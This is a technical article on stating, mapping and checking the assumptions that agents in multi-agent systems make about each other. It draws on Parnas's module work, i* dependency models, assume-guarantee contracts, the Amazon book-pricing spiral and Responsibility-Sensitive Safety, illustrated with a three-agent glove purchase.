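# Specifying and auditing assumptions between agents in multi-agent AI systems

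## What it means for one agent to assume something about another

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in the same environment and whose results depend on one another. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task and affects things outside itself. It might order stock for a hospital, quote prices for a supplier or book vans for a delivery company. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote. Learned agents, including those built on language models, get their behaviour from training instead.

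An agent that works with others usually succeeds only if they behave in certain ways. An assumption is a condition on other agents or the surroundings that must hold for an agent to behave as intended, whether or not anyone has stated it. A guarantee is what an agent commits to do as long as its assumptions hold, and formal contracts pair the two. For example, a supplier's agent may guarantee that goods will leave the warehouse within a day, assuming a van arrives to collect them. Specifying an assumption means writing it down precisely enough that it could turn out false. Auditing it means having someone other than the agent check that it has been written down, is supported by evidence and is still true.

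### Modules and the assumptions between them

The idea is older than most work on agents. Colyer (2016), in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, summarises a 1971 paper in which the software engineer David Parnas argued that the real connections between the parts of a large program, or modules, are the assumptions they make about each other. Programmers had been describing these connections as calls and shared data. It follows from Parnas's argument that a programmer can safely change a module only in ways that leave the other modules' assumptions about it true.

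In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. In the first design, every module depended on how the lines were laid out in memory, so every module would have had to change if the program stopped holding all the lines there at once. In the second, only one module depended on how the lines were stored, and the others requested characters from it, so the same change would have affected only that module. Parnas considered the second design better but found a flaw in it. Its specification guaranteed that the rearranged lines would be supplied in a particular order, which the other modules did not need and which ruled out some simpler ways of building the program.

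Later work on the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft made this point part of a definition. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, defines a program's module structure to include the assumptions that the team responsible for each module may make about the other modules. The word "may" makes this a list of what a team is permitted to rely on, and its members could also be relying on other things. *A Procedure for Designing Abstract Interfaces for Device Interface Modules*, by Britton, Parker and Parnas, gives the definition closest to the one above, in which the assumptions that program A makes about program B are the properties of B that must be true for A to work properly. They include the meaning and limits of the data that pass between the programs, the order of events, and what happens when something goes wrong.

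Unstated assumptions can cause long delays, as *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) shows. The team set out to build a software design tool from four existing packages, all with source code and all already used in other projects. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years. Three of the packages had their own event-handling loops, which were incompatible with one another. The database package's developers had assumed that the tools using it would never cooperate, so it treated any simultaneous access as a conflict and blocked it. These were reasonable assumptions for developers who had never seen the system their packages would join. This is one team's diagnosis of its own overrun, so the figures don't show what usually happens, but in a later article Garlan and colleagues still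 considered such mismatch an important concern for software engineering.

### A purchase by three agents

The problem is harder for agents owned by different organisations than for Garlan's packages. Suppose a hospital needs 200 boxes of examination gloves by noon on Friday. Its purchasing program, the buyer's agent, asks a supplier's program, the seller's agent, for a quote. The seller's agent checks the stock, books a Wednesday collection with a delivery company's program, the carrier's agent, and replies with a price and a delivery time. The buyer's agent places the order. The carrier collects and delivers the boxes, and its agent sends a delivery report. When the report arrives, the buyer's agent pays the seller.

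None of the three organisations can read another's code, and each can replace its own agent without asking the other two. No one is in charge of the whole purchase the way the Navy was in charge of the A-7 software. Yet each agent depends on the other two at almost every step, and most of what it depends on is not in the messages.

### Belief, requirement and prediction

An agent can assume something that it does not represent at all. Assumptions differ in this way from beliefs, which an agent represents, perhaps as database entries or probabilities, and can revise when evidence comes in. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, gave an example of an unrepresented assumption in a comment on Colyer's post. HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop's file system, depended on several threads being able to write safely to the same output stream. The Java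 specification did not require streams to allow this, but Hadoop's stream happened to. A new encrypted version of the stream did not, and HBase broke. The Hadoop developers concluded that applications had come to rely on the old behaviour, so they documented it and patched the new stream.

The case also shows a limit of Parnas's remedy. He argued that good programmers use whatever information they have, so designers should hide a module's inner workings from people who should not rely on them. In a 2016 reply to Colyer, he still held that developers should receive documentation of the interface instead of the source code. But the Hadoop developer complained about behaviour, which anyone who runs the software can come to depend on without reading its code. The problem is worse with learned agents, because training can fit an agent to regularities in its partners that no person ever noticed,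 and sometimes to conventions that the partners share.

A requirement is a demand that somebody places on a system. The same sentence can be a requirement for one party and an assumption for another. "The gloves arrive by noon on Friday" is a requirement on the carrier's agent if the delivery company has told its programmers to meet the times it quotes. For the buyer's agent it is an assumption, because the hospital has no say in how the carrier's agent works and can only plan around it. If the delivery company drops the requirement, the buyer's assumption doesn't change, but there is less reason to rely on it.

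Two agents can also make the same prediction but different assumptions. If the buyer's agent predicts a 10 per cent chance of late delivery and keeps three days of gloves in reserve, it does not assume punctual delivery, because it can still do its job when the van is late. An agent that makes the same prediction but keeps no reserve does assume punctual delivery. An agent's assumptions depend on what would make it fail, so asking for its forecasts may not reveal them. A designer can therefore sometimes remove an assumption by giving the agent something sensible to do when the condition does not hold.

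### What the assumptions are about

The purchase contains assumptions on at least six subjects.

| Subject | Who relies on whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Seller on buyer | The buyer's agent does not cancel a confirmed order when a cheaper offer appears. |
| Ability | Seller on carrier | The carrier has a van with room for 200 boxes on Wednesday. |
| Meaning of data | Buyer on seller | "Quantity: 200" counts boxes and not single gloves, and the price includes tax. |
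| Timing | Buyer on seller | The quote stays open for the two hours that the hospital needs to approve it. |
| Authority and honesty | Seller on buyer; buyer on carrier | The buyer's agent has the hospital's permission to spend the money. The carrier's agent reports a delivery only if one took place. |
| Independence of errors | Buyer on seller and carrier | The seller's count of the boxes and the carrier's count do not go wrong together. |

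These kinds of assumption overlap, and a single late delivery may involve two or three of them. Sorting them is useful mainly because they call for different evidence. A trial run can show whether the carrier's agent is able to book a van, but it provides little evidence of honesty. To check honesty, the buyer needs a record that the carrier does not control, such as the log at the hospital's own loading bay. To settle the meaning of "quantity", the parties need a shared definition. A history of successful orders cannot replace that definition if every order so far has been for goods sold singly.

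The least obvious assumption on the list is that errors are independent. The buyer's agent might treat matching counts from the seller and the carrier as two confirmations that 200 boxes left the warehouse. But if the carrier's agent copies the number from the seller's label, there is only one count, and a wrong label produces two matching wrong reports. Examining each agent alone might find no fault in either.

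The older software lists cover the first four subjects reasonably well. Britton and colleagues name data, the order of events and undesired events, while Garlan and colleagues sort assumptions by whether they concern the components, the connections between them, the overall structure or the construction process. Neither list includes honesty or authority to act, presumably because the modules of the A-7 software belonged to a single project and Garlan's packages had no interests of their own.

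### The two booksellers

In a well-documented case from April 2011, an assumption about behaviour failed between two Amazon pricing programs so simple that they barely count as agents. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that a member of Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

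Eisen followed the listing day by day and worked out both rules from the prices alone. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The first rule makes sense for a seller who has the book and wants to be just below the competition. Eisen's preferred explanation for the second is that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a margin. He was guessing at the motives, but the factors fit the prices very closely.

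Write p for profnath's price and b for bordeebook's, with n counting the rounds:

p(n+1) = 0.9983 × b(n)

b(n) = 1.270589 × p(n)

Substituting the second line into the first gives p(n+1) = 1.2684 × p(n), so each round raises the price by almost 27 per cent. Nobody recorded the starting price, but a price of $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. The formula matches the recorded prices. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57 soon after he began watching, and applying the formula for eight more rounds gives a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak he recorded on 18 April.

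Either rule is harmless if the other seller's price is fixed. If bordeebook's price stays at $100, profnath's moves to $99.83 and stops, and if profnath's stays at $100, bordeebook's moves to about $127.06 and stops. Each rule was therefore safe only if the other seller's price did not respond to its own, and each rule broke that condition for the other. Whether prices rose depended on the product of the two factors, which neither seller could have calculated from its own program alone. Any multiple for bordeebook above about 1.0017 would have pushed prices up, though a smaller multiple would have done so more slowly. Testing either program against a file of past prices would have found nothing wrong, because past prices do not respond to the program's prices.

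On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Someone had evidently noticed the high price. But bordeebook's rule was still running unchanged, so the climb would have started again if profnath had resumed its old rule. Eisen remarked that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its prices. A ceiling of, say, $500 would have limited the damage, but it would not have made the assumption true.

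### Stated, documented, checkable, checked

The word "hidden" can describe several different conditions, including that of the booksellers' assumption. An assumption can pass through four stages, and each requires different work.

An assumption is **stated** once someone has put it into words or symbols specific enough to be wrong. "The carrier's agent reports each delivery within 30 minutes of handover" is a stated assumption, but "the carrier is dependable" is too vague to be one. Stating assumptions is harder than it sounds. For each device on the A-7 aircraft, Britton and colleagues wrote a list of assumptions in prose and a separate specification of the functions that other programs could call. They tried to write the lists first, but discovered many of the necessary assumptions only when they designed the functions. An early draft for the sensor that measures altitude and airspeed included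 the assumption that air pressure at sea level is constant. Reviewers objected that other programs would then have to correct for the actual pressure themselves, so the final version let a program supply it. Some assumptions that had seemed too innocuous to record turned out to be false.

An assumption is **documented** if it is written down where the people who rely on it, and the people who could break it, will find it. A documented assumption can still become false. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, Parnas describes compiler and database specialists who agreed on a data format over lunch and wrote it on a napkin, which somebody copied and filed. The format later changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the components failed to work together.

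An assumption is **checkable** if someone with the right access can make an observation that would come out differently if the assumption were false. Access differs between agents. The hospital can compare the carrier's delivery reports with the log at its loading bay, but the seller has no such log and must trust the reports. The stages need not come in order. Anyone with a web browser could check the booksellers' assumption, and Eisen found it false within days, although as far as anyone knows neither seller had ever stated it.

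Finally, an assumption is **checked** when someone has made the observation, on known versions of the agents and on a known date. The A-7 programmers planned to include code in the development version of their software to catch improper calls from other programs, and to leave most of it out of the production version, where there was no room for it. Both versions assumed that other programs made proper calls, but only the development version would test that assumption as the software ran. Checks also go out of date. If the delivery company replaces the model behind the carrier's agent on Thursday night, the checks the hospital made on Wednesday were of a version that is no longer in use.

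## Mapping which agents depend on which

To write down what the buyer's agent assumes about the carrier's agent, someone must first notice that the buyer's agent relies on it. Software engineers and multi-agent researchers map these relationships with a node for each agent and an arrow for each dependency, where one agent needs another to achieve a goal, do a task or supply a resource. Each arrow is a place to look for assumptions, because the agent being relied on may fail to provide what is needed.

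### Yu's strategic dependency model

Eric Yu of the University of Toronto invented the i* notation (pronounced "i-star") in the mid-1990s for the start of a software project, when analysts are still asking why an organisation wants a new system. His paper *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering* describes people, organisations and programs alike as actors that have goals and depend on each other. One actor, the depender, relies on another, the dependee, for something it needs, the dependum. An actor can achieve more by depending on others than it could alone, but it becomes vulnerable if they do not deliver.

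There are four types of dependum, which differ in how much choice they leave the dependee. Yu's example is a person trying to arrange a meeting:

- In a **goal dependency**, the dependee must bring about some result and may choose how. The organiser needs the participants to attend, and how they get there is up to them.
- In a **task dependency**, the dependee must follow a set procedure. Scheduling software needs the organiser to enter a range of dates in a particular way.
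- In a **resource dependency**, the dependee only has to supply something. The organiser needs each participant's agreement to a date, and if someone does not agree, finding another date is the organiser's problem.
- In a **soft-goal dependency**, there is no clear-cut test of success. The organiser wants to be assured that an important guest will come, and the organiser decides whether a telephone call is assurance enough.

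The type of a dependency affects what the depender assumes. In a goal dependency, the depender assumes that the dependee can find a method that works. In a task dependency, the depender has chosen the method, so it assumes both that the dependee will follow the steps and that the steps are sufficient.

*iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) is a revision of the notation, written after two years of discussion among its users. It replaces soft goals with "qualities", whose required level may be exact or vague, and gives each dependency two optional entries. One records why the depender needs the dependum, and the other records how the dependee intends to provide it. A modeller who does not know can leave either blank, and the second will often stay blank when the agents come from different organisations.

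Yu also drew the meeting before and after the organiser starts using scheduling software. The software collects dates and finds one that suits everybody. The organiser still depends directly on the participants to attend, because the software has no stake in whether they do. The software also adds a dependency because participants must now enter their dates in its format. A depender that delegates work therefore keeps some of its old dependencies and may acquire new ones.

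### The purchase as an i* model

The table below lists the main dependencies in the glove purchase. The last column, which is not part of Yu's dependency diagram, lists what would have to be true for the depender to get what it needs.

| Depender | Dependee | Dependum | Type | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | 200 boxes at the hospital by noon on Friday | Goal | The seller has the stock and can find a way to get it there in time. |
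| Seller's agent | Carrier's agent | Collection on Wednesday, as booked | Task | The carrier keeps to the booking, and a Wednesday collection is early enough. |
| Seller's agent | Carrier's agent | Careful handling | Soft goal | Both companies have a similar idea of how much damage is too much. |
| Carrier's agent | Seller's agent | Labelled boxes, ready to load | Resource | The boxes are ready when the van comes, and the address on them is right. |
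| Buyer's agent | Carrier's agent | Delivery report | Resource | The carrier reports a delivery only after making one. |
| Seller's agent | Carrier's agent | Delivery report sent to the buyer | Goal | The report reaches the buyer and identifies the order. |
| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Payment | Resource | The buyer's agent may spend the money and waits for nothing except the report. |

The sixth row is easy to overlook because the seller's agent neither sends nor receives the delivery report. People find it only by asking what the seller needs in order to be paid. Rows five and six concern the same message, but Dalpiaz and colleagues' rules require a separate dependum for each because one dependency can succeed where the other fails. If the report had no order number, the buyer's agent would know that some gloves had arrived, but not which invoice to pay.

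Yu provides a second diagram for the reasoning inside each actor, where analysts can record the beliefs behind a judgement that a routine will work. In the meeting example, one belief is that participants will supply their dates because it is in their own interest. An analyst can challenge any of these beliefs and ask for a justification. The assumptions in the table would belong in this second diagram, although the hospital could only guess at the reasoning inside the other two companies' agents.

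### Who needs whom in return

An assumption that another agent will cooperate is easier to justify if that agent needs something back. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi based a theory of social power on such dependence, in which an agent has power over any agent that depends on it. *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (Sichman and Demazeau, 1995) turned this idea into a procedure that an agent can run for itself. Each agent keeps a table of every agent's goals, plans, resources and possible actions. An agent is autonomous for a goal if it can carry out every action in at least one of its plans for that goal. If it has plans but cannot complete any of them alone, it depends on any agent that can perform one of the missing actions.

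The procedure then checks whether the second agent also depends on the first. The dependence is unilateral if the second agent needs nothing from the first. It is mutual if each needs the other for the same goal, as when a doctoral student needs an adviser's signature to register and the adviser also wants the student registered. It is reciprocal if they need each other for different goals, as when the buyer's agent needs gloves from the seller's agent, which needs payment in return. The seller's and carrier's agents come close to mutual dependence if both have completed delivery as a goal, since the seller's agent has the boxes ready and the carrier's agent moves them.

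Sichman and Demazeau recommend that an agent choosing among capable partners prefer one that depends on it for the same goal, because that partner is more likely to cooperate. Their argument is based on incentives, not experiments, but it suggests that the purchase is weakest where the buyer's agent depends on the carrier's agent for an honest report. According to the table, the carrier's agent needs nothing from the buyer's agent, so any reason to expect honesty has to come from elsewhere, such as the carrier's wish to keep the seller's business.

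Agents can also be wrong about who depends on whom. In one of Sichman and Demazeau's examples, a plan needs two actions. The first agent can perform one and believes that the second agent can perform the other, so it infers that they need each other. But the second agent cannot perform that action, and it correctly infers that it has nothing to offer. The paper proves that when one agent infers a two-way dependence that it thinks both recognise, and the other does not infer the same, their tables about each other must differ. An auditor could therefore ask each company separately for its map and look for disagreements. Matching maps would be weaker evidence, because two companies can share a mistake.

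Agents may never discover some dependencies this way. Suppose one agent needs a second agent's help but does not know the second could provide it, while the second can reach its own goal alone. Neither has a reason to start a conversation, so, as Sichman and Demazeau note, neither may ever detect the dependence. Their analysis also assumes that each agent knows which actions it can perform itself. That is reasonable for a program with a written list of actions, but a learned agent may be wrong about its own abilities too.

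### What each side must observe, predict and direct

To keep a dependency working, a designer needs to know more than that it exists. Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, who studied coordination across several disciplines, defined it in 1994 as managing dependencies between activities. In the purchase, an arrow from one agent to another does not show that the seller has to finish packing before the van arrives, or that the carrier cannot send the same van on two routes at once.

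In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) drew on this definition in a design method for people and robots that work together. They say an agent is dependent when it lacks knowledge, skill, ability or a resource that an activity requires. A relationship with another party can make up for the lack but may create a further dependency. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around also needs a way to control where the dog goes.

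Under this method, the parties may need three things from one another. Observability means each can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. Directability means each can influence what the other does, whether by a command or just a warning. The aim is to have enough of each to support the dependency, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

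To find out where these are needed, designers fill in an interdependence analysis table. They break the job into subtasks and list the capacities that each subtask requires. For each possible division of labour, they use colours to grade the agent that would do the work (the performer) and the agents that might support it. The performer is green if it can do the subtask, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red if it has none. A supporting agent is green if its help would improve efficiency, yellow if its help would improve reliability, orange if its help is required, and red if it cannot help.

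For the delivery report, the carrier's agent might be yellow as the performer, because drivers sometimes scan the wrong label. The buyer's agent might be yellow as a supporter, because it could catch such errors by comparing the report with the log at the hospital's loading bay. To do this, it must be able to observe the log and predict roughly when the report will come. It must also be able to direct the carrier's agent to correct a false report, but the purchase includes no channel for that, because the seller made the booking and the carrier's agent sends the buyer's agent only reports. The exercise therefore reveals a missing connection as well as an assumption.

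Johnson and colleagues also separate hard dependencies, without which the job cannot be done, from soft ones, which only improve it. One of their examples of a soft dependency is a message that someone is running late. A soft dependency can become hard without anyone deciding that it should. If the carrier's agent usually warns of delays, the buyer's agent may start to take silence to mean that the van is on time. It then assumes that the carrier's agent will always send a warning, though the carrier never promised one.

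The method works best when one design team knows what every party can do and can change how they interact. Nobody involved in the purchase is in that position. The hospital can grade its own agent from tests, but it may have to rely on the carrier's claims to fill in the carrier's column.

### Correct connections, conflicting assumptions

A system can have all the right connections and still not work. Garlan and colleagues knew what job each of the four packages in their design tool, Aesop, had to do, yet the tool took two years to assemble instead of six months. Aesop produced customised environments for drawing and analysing software designs. It needed a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two ways for programs to communicate. A program could trigger an action in another through a direct call, or broadcast a change to any program registered to be notified of it.

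Even the finished prototype was slow. Saving a simple diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes at first, and still took many seconds after the team tuned the system. Starting a minimal environment took about three minutes. The team traced almost all its difficulties to conflicting assumptions, which it sorted into four classes.

| Class of assumption | An example from Aesop | Result |
|---|---|---|
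| Components | The broadcast package expected every program to have a graphical interface. | Even compilers had to include a graphics library. |
| Connectors | The broadcast package carried text, the call package carried data in the format of the C language, and the tools worked with C++ and database objects. | Translation on every call to the database caused the worst delays. |
| Overall structure | The database expected to sit at the centre of a star, with tools that never dealt with each other directly. | The team had to write its own program to manage shared access. |
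| Order of construction | Several packages each expected the rest of the program to be ordinary code, finished before their own was added. | The team had to feed one package's output into the next in a fixed order and then rebuild the tools. |

A diagram of Aesop's boxes and lines would look the same with or without these conflicts. The second class applies most directly to agents. In Aesop, a program that had sent a request through the broadcast package had to handle any unrelated messages that arrived before the reply. The seller's agent could face the same problem if the buyer's agent changes the order while the carrier's agent is still considering the booking.

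The article's first recommendation was to make such assumptions explicit, but engineers then lacked the vocabulary and conventions to do so. When Garlan and colleagues returned to the subject in 2009, they found that the tools had improved. Developers could prevent some mismatches by working within a standard framework and repair others with adapters that translate between parts. Standard languages for describing a system's structure had appeared, and some could record timing and resource use. But few people used them well, and the common ones did little to help detect mismatches automatically. The 2009 article is a reflection by the original team and does not measure how often mismatch occurs.

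The 2009 article also describes problems that had hardly arisen in the Aesop project. Components on the internet may have to deal with malicious partners, and protecting them fully can make them slower and more expensive. Many systems now change their parts while running, whereas the 1995 article treated mismatch as something developers encounter before a system goes into use. If the delivery company replaces its agent between the booking and the collection, a mismatch can appear halfway through the purchase.

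### What a map leaves out

A map can include only what its makers know about. Yu did not expect his models of actors' reasoning to be complete, since they typically contain only the concerns that the people involved have raised. The table of the purchase, for example, omits the carrier's need for the hospital's loading bay to be open when the van arrives. Nobody listed this because the bay has always been open. If the hospital closes the bay for repairs on Friday, the van can arrive on time and still be unable to unload. Adding the dependency would also change the earlier analysis, because the carrier's agent would then depend on the buyer's.

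Maps also go out of date. In *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, Fisher, Dennis and Hepple complained that many methods for designing agents do not explicitly model the structural relations between them, and that those that do tend to show only the system's initial arrangement. If the seller's agent switches to a different carrier, four of the seven rows in the table get a new dependee, a fifth gets a new depender, and the evidence about the old carrier no longer applies.

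Shared sources are harder to spot. If the seller's and carrier's agents take their journey times from the same traffic service, their delivery estimates can go wrong together. On an i* map the estimates are two dependums from two dependees, and under Dalpiaz and colleagues' rules a modeller cannot draw them as one. A modeller could add the traffic service as a fourth actor that both agents depend on, but only after finding out that both use it. The same difficulty arises when two agents run on the same underlying model.

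Even a complete and current map would leave out the conditions attached to each dependency. For example, the arrow from the buyer's agent to the seller's looks the same whether the seller promised delivery by noon on Friday unconditionally or only for orders confirmed within two hours of the quote.

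## Contracts that pair assumptions with guarantees

Programmers can attach conditions to parts of a program in the same form as a promise to deliver by noon on Friday if the buyer confirms within two hours. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language, proposed a method he called design by contract, which treats every call from one part to another as a contract between a client and a supplier. The client must ensure that a precondition is true before the call, for example that a list has at least one entry. The supplier must then make a postcondition true by the time it finishes, for example by returning the largest entry. The parts may also share an invariant, a condition they must all preserve, such as keeping recorded stock from falling below zero.

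This division also settles who is at fault: the client if the precondition was false, and the supplier if the precondition was true but the postcondition was false. Suppose the gloves arrive on Monday. The seller's agent broke its promise if the buyer's agent took one hour to confirm the order, but not if it took three. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that one component's postcondition can also supply the next one's precondition, so engineers can combine components without examining their insides.

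Meyer's preconditions and postconditions apply at two moments, the start and the end of a call. The purchase takes several days, and the seller's agent relies on events long after it accepts the order, such as the van's arrival on Wednesday. Its contract therefore has to cover the whole purchase.

### Assumptions and guarantees as sets of behaviours

Albert Benveniste and colleagues developed a general theory of such contracts for engineered systems. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies it to language-model agents in ContrAgent, a system that checks contracts while an agent runs. A contract is a triple C = (V, A, G). V is a list of variables, such as the times of order and delivery. A behaviour is one complete history of their values. The assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the agent's surroundings do what it needs, and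 the guarantee G is the set in which the agent does what it promised.

An agent M is a valid implementation of the contract if every behaviour it can produce is either inside G or outside A:

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

The "not A" means that the agent has no obligations once its assumption fails. If the buyer's agent confirms five minutes late, the seller's agent can take a month to deliver and still honour the contract. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider this too brittle for agents built on language models. They propose "robust" contracts, in which a small breach of the assumption can weaken the guarantee only in proportion to the breach. This requires measuring how far one behaviour is from another. Minutes of delay are easy to measure, but researchers do not yet have a suitable measure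 for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language.

The surroundings, including all the other agents, are a valid environment if everything they can do falls within A. A contract is compatible if at least one valid environment exists, so A must not be empty. A seller's contract that required confirmation both before and after the quote would fail this test. A contract is consistent if at least one valid implementation exists, so G ∪ (not A) must not be empty. This test is weak because the agent honours the contract whenever the assumption fails, so even an impossible guarantee passes if the assumption could fail.

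A trigger, an event that creates an obligation during the run, belongs in the guarantee rather than the assumption. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent guarantees to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service gives it valid authorisation information. The customer's refund request is a trigger, so it goes in the guarantee. Similarly, if the seller's contract listed "the buyer places an order" as an assumption, every day without an order would count as a failure by the buyer.

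Contracts also show when one agent can safely replace another. A new contract refines an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Formally, every behaviour in A must also be in the new assumption A′, and every behaviour in G′ ∪ (not A′) must also be in G ∪ (not A). If a seller's new agent accepts confirmation within four hours and delivers by noon on Thursday, its contract refines the old one, and the buyer's agent can go on as before. If the new agent delivers on Thursday but needs confirmation within one hour, its contract does not refine the old one, and a hospital that takes 90 minutes to approve an order can no longer rely on the delivery.

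### Composing the buyer's and seller's contracts

Composing two agents' contracts shows what the agents guarantee together and what they still need from everyone else. The simplified contracts below use four true-or-false conditions.

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | b: a hospital manager approves the purchase. | c: the agent confirms the order within two hours of the quote. |
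| Seller's agent | c, and also v: the van collects on Wednesday and keeps to its schedule. | d: the boxes arrive by noon on Friday. |

The calculation begins by writing each assumption into its guarantee. The buyer's agent guarantees "if b, then c", and the seller's agent guarantees "if c and v, then d". This changes nothing about which agents count as valid implementations. The pair's joint guarantee is that both statements hold:

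G = (if b, then c) and (if c and v, then d)

The pair's assumption should be the weakest condition on the rest of the world that lets each agent rely on the other. The theory defines it as:

A = (b and c and v) or (not G)

The formula includes "not G" so that it doesn't require the rest of the world to rule out behaviour that can occur only if one of the two agents breaks its own guarantee. This makes the formula much simpler, because if both agents keep their contracts and b is true, c must be true as well. The pair therefore needs only b and v from outside to guarantee d. The seller's assumption about prompt confirmation is no longer needed because the buyer's guarantee covers it.

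Counting cases confirms this. Four true-or-false conditions give 16 combinations, and the joint guarantee permits ten of them. Only one of those ten also satisfies A, the one in which the manager approves, the agent confirms, the van comes and the gloves arrive.

Adding the carrier's contract would remove v in the same way, but it would add the carrier's own assumptions, such as that the loading bay is open. When all three contracts are in place, the remaining assumptions are those that no agent in the purchase has promised to meet, and the three companies need to check these or insure against their failure.

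The result depends on c having the same meaning in both contracts. If the seller's agent counts the two hours from when it sends the quote and the buyer's agent counts from when it receives it, the buyer's guarantee does not quite cover the seller's assumption. The calculation also shows only that the contracts fit together. Checking that each agent correctly implements its own contract is a separate task, and a much harder one when the agent's behaviour comes from training.

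### When each guarantee rests on the other

The composition above runs in one direction, from the manager's approval to the buyer's confirmation to the delivery, but agents often rely on each other in both directions. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy, Cliff Jones, and later Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out when such circular reasoning is sound. Soundness depends on whether the guarantees are safety properties ("nothing bad has happened yet") or liveness properties ("something good will happen").

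Take a safety example. After the order is confirmed, the buyer's agent promises not to cancel as long as the seller's agent has not raised the price. The seller's agent promises not to raise the price as long as the buyer's agent has not cancelled. Each promise rests on the other, yet together they work, by induction on the steps of the run:

1. At step 0, the moment of confirmation, nobody has cancelled and nobody has raised the price.
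2. Suppose that this is still true at step n. Each agent's assumption has held so far, so each agent must keep its promise through step n + 1.
3. It is therefore true at every step.

In other words, one agent would have to break its promise first, while its own assumption still held. The argument requires each promise to extend one step beyond the assumption it rests on. If one agent promised only not to cancel unless the other raised the price at the same instant, and the other promised the reverse, both could break off at once and each could cite the other's breach as its excuse.

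*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses the same kind of induction for a single agent and its tools. A gatekeeping program called the Airlock receives the agent's requests to use tools, along with proposed proofs. The paper's main theorem is that a contract, once started, holds at every instant until it closes, whatever requests the agent sends. Its proof takes the Airlock's operations in turn and shows that each begins in a state that complies with the contract and preserves compliance throughout. The theorem depends on several assumptions, including that the models of the agent's surroundings are accurate.

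The circular argument fails for liveness. Suppose the seller's agent promises to ship once the buyer has paid, and the buyer's agent promises to pay once the seller has shipped. If neither does anything, both have kept their promises. The induction cannot start because at step 0 there is no payment or shipment, and neither agent is obliged to produce one. A deadline such as "ship within a day of payment" doesn't help, because it applies only after a payment has been made.

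These two contracts pass the earlier tests because each is consistent and compatible. Their joint guarantee permits the outcome everyone wants, in which the seller ships and the buyer pays. But it also permits an outcome in which nothing happens, and an auditor who looked only for broken promises would find none in that case.

To avoid this circularity, one agent has to act without waiting for the other. In the glove purchase, the seller's agent ships as soon as the buyer's agent confirms the order, so the seller takes the risk that the hospital won't pay. An escrow service would divide the risk differently, but both companies would have to rely on a fourth party. The buyer's agent would pay the service on confirmation, the seller's agent would ship once the service reported that it held the money, and the service would release the money on delivery.

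### A worked case from automated driving

Drivers also depend on one another, and researchers have put numbers on the assumptions involved. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-systems company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules start from the fact that no car can guarantee its own safety, since a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. The most a car can guarantee is that it will never cause an accident and will allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

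They also argued that test driving could not replace such rules. Human driving in the United States produces about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. A system with exactly the failure rate in question would still have at least a 13 per cent chance of completing the test without a fatal accident. The company would also have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

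Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, reads these rules as contracts between road users. Every driver must respect five informal principles, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, and may assume that the others respect them too. For each traffic situation, RSS adds a condition that a car can check at once and a response that keeps it safe if it starts while the condition is true. For two cars in one lane, the response is to brake comfortably after a short reaction time. The condition is that the gap between them exceeds:

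max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's longest response time, a is its greatest acceleration, b_own is its hardest comfortable braking, and b_front is the hardest braking it assumes the front car will do. The formula takes the distance the rear car travels before stopping if it accelerates throughout the response time, and subtracts the distance the front car travels in an emergency stop. Hasuo proves that, as long as b_own is smaller than b_front, the gap is narrowest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the cars don't collide if they are apart at those two moments.

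Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s².

| Response time of rear car | Assumed hardest braking of front car | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |

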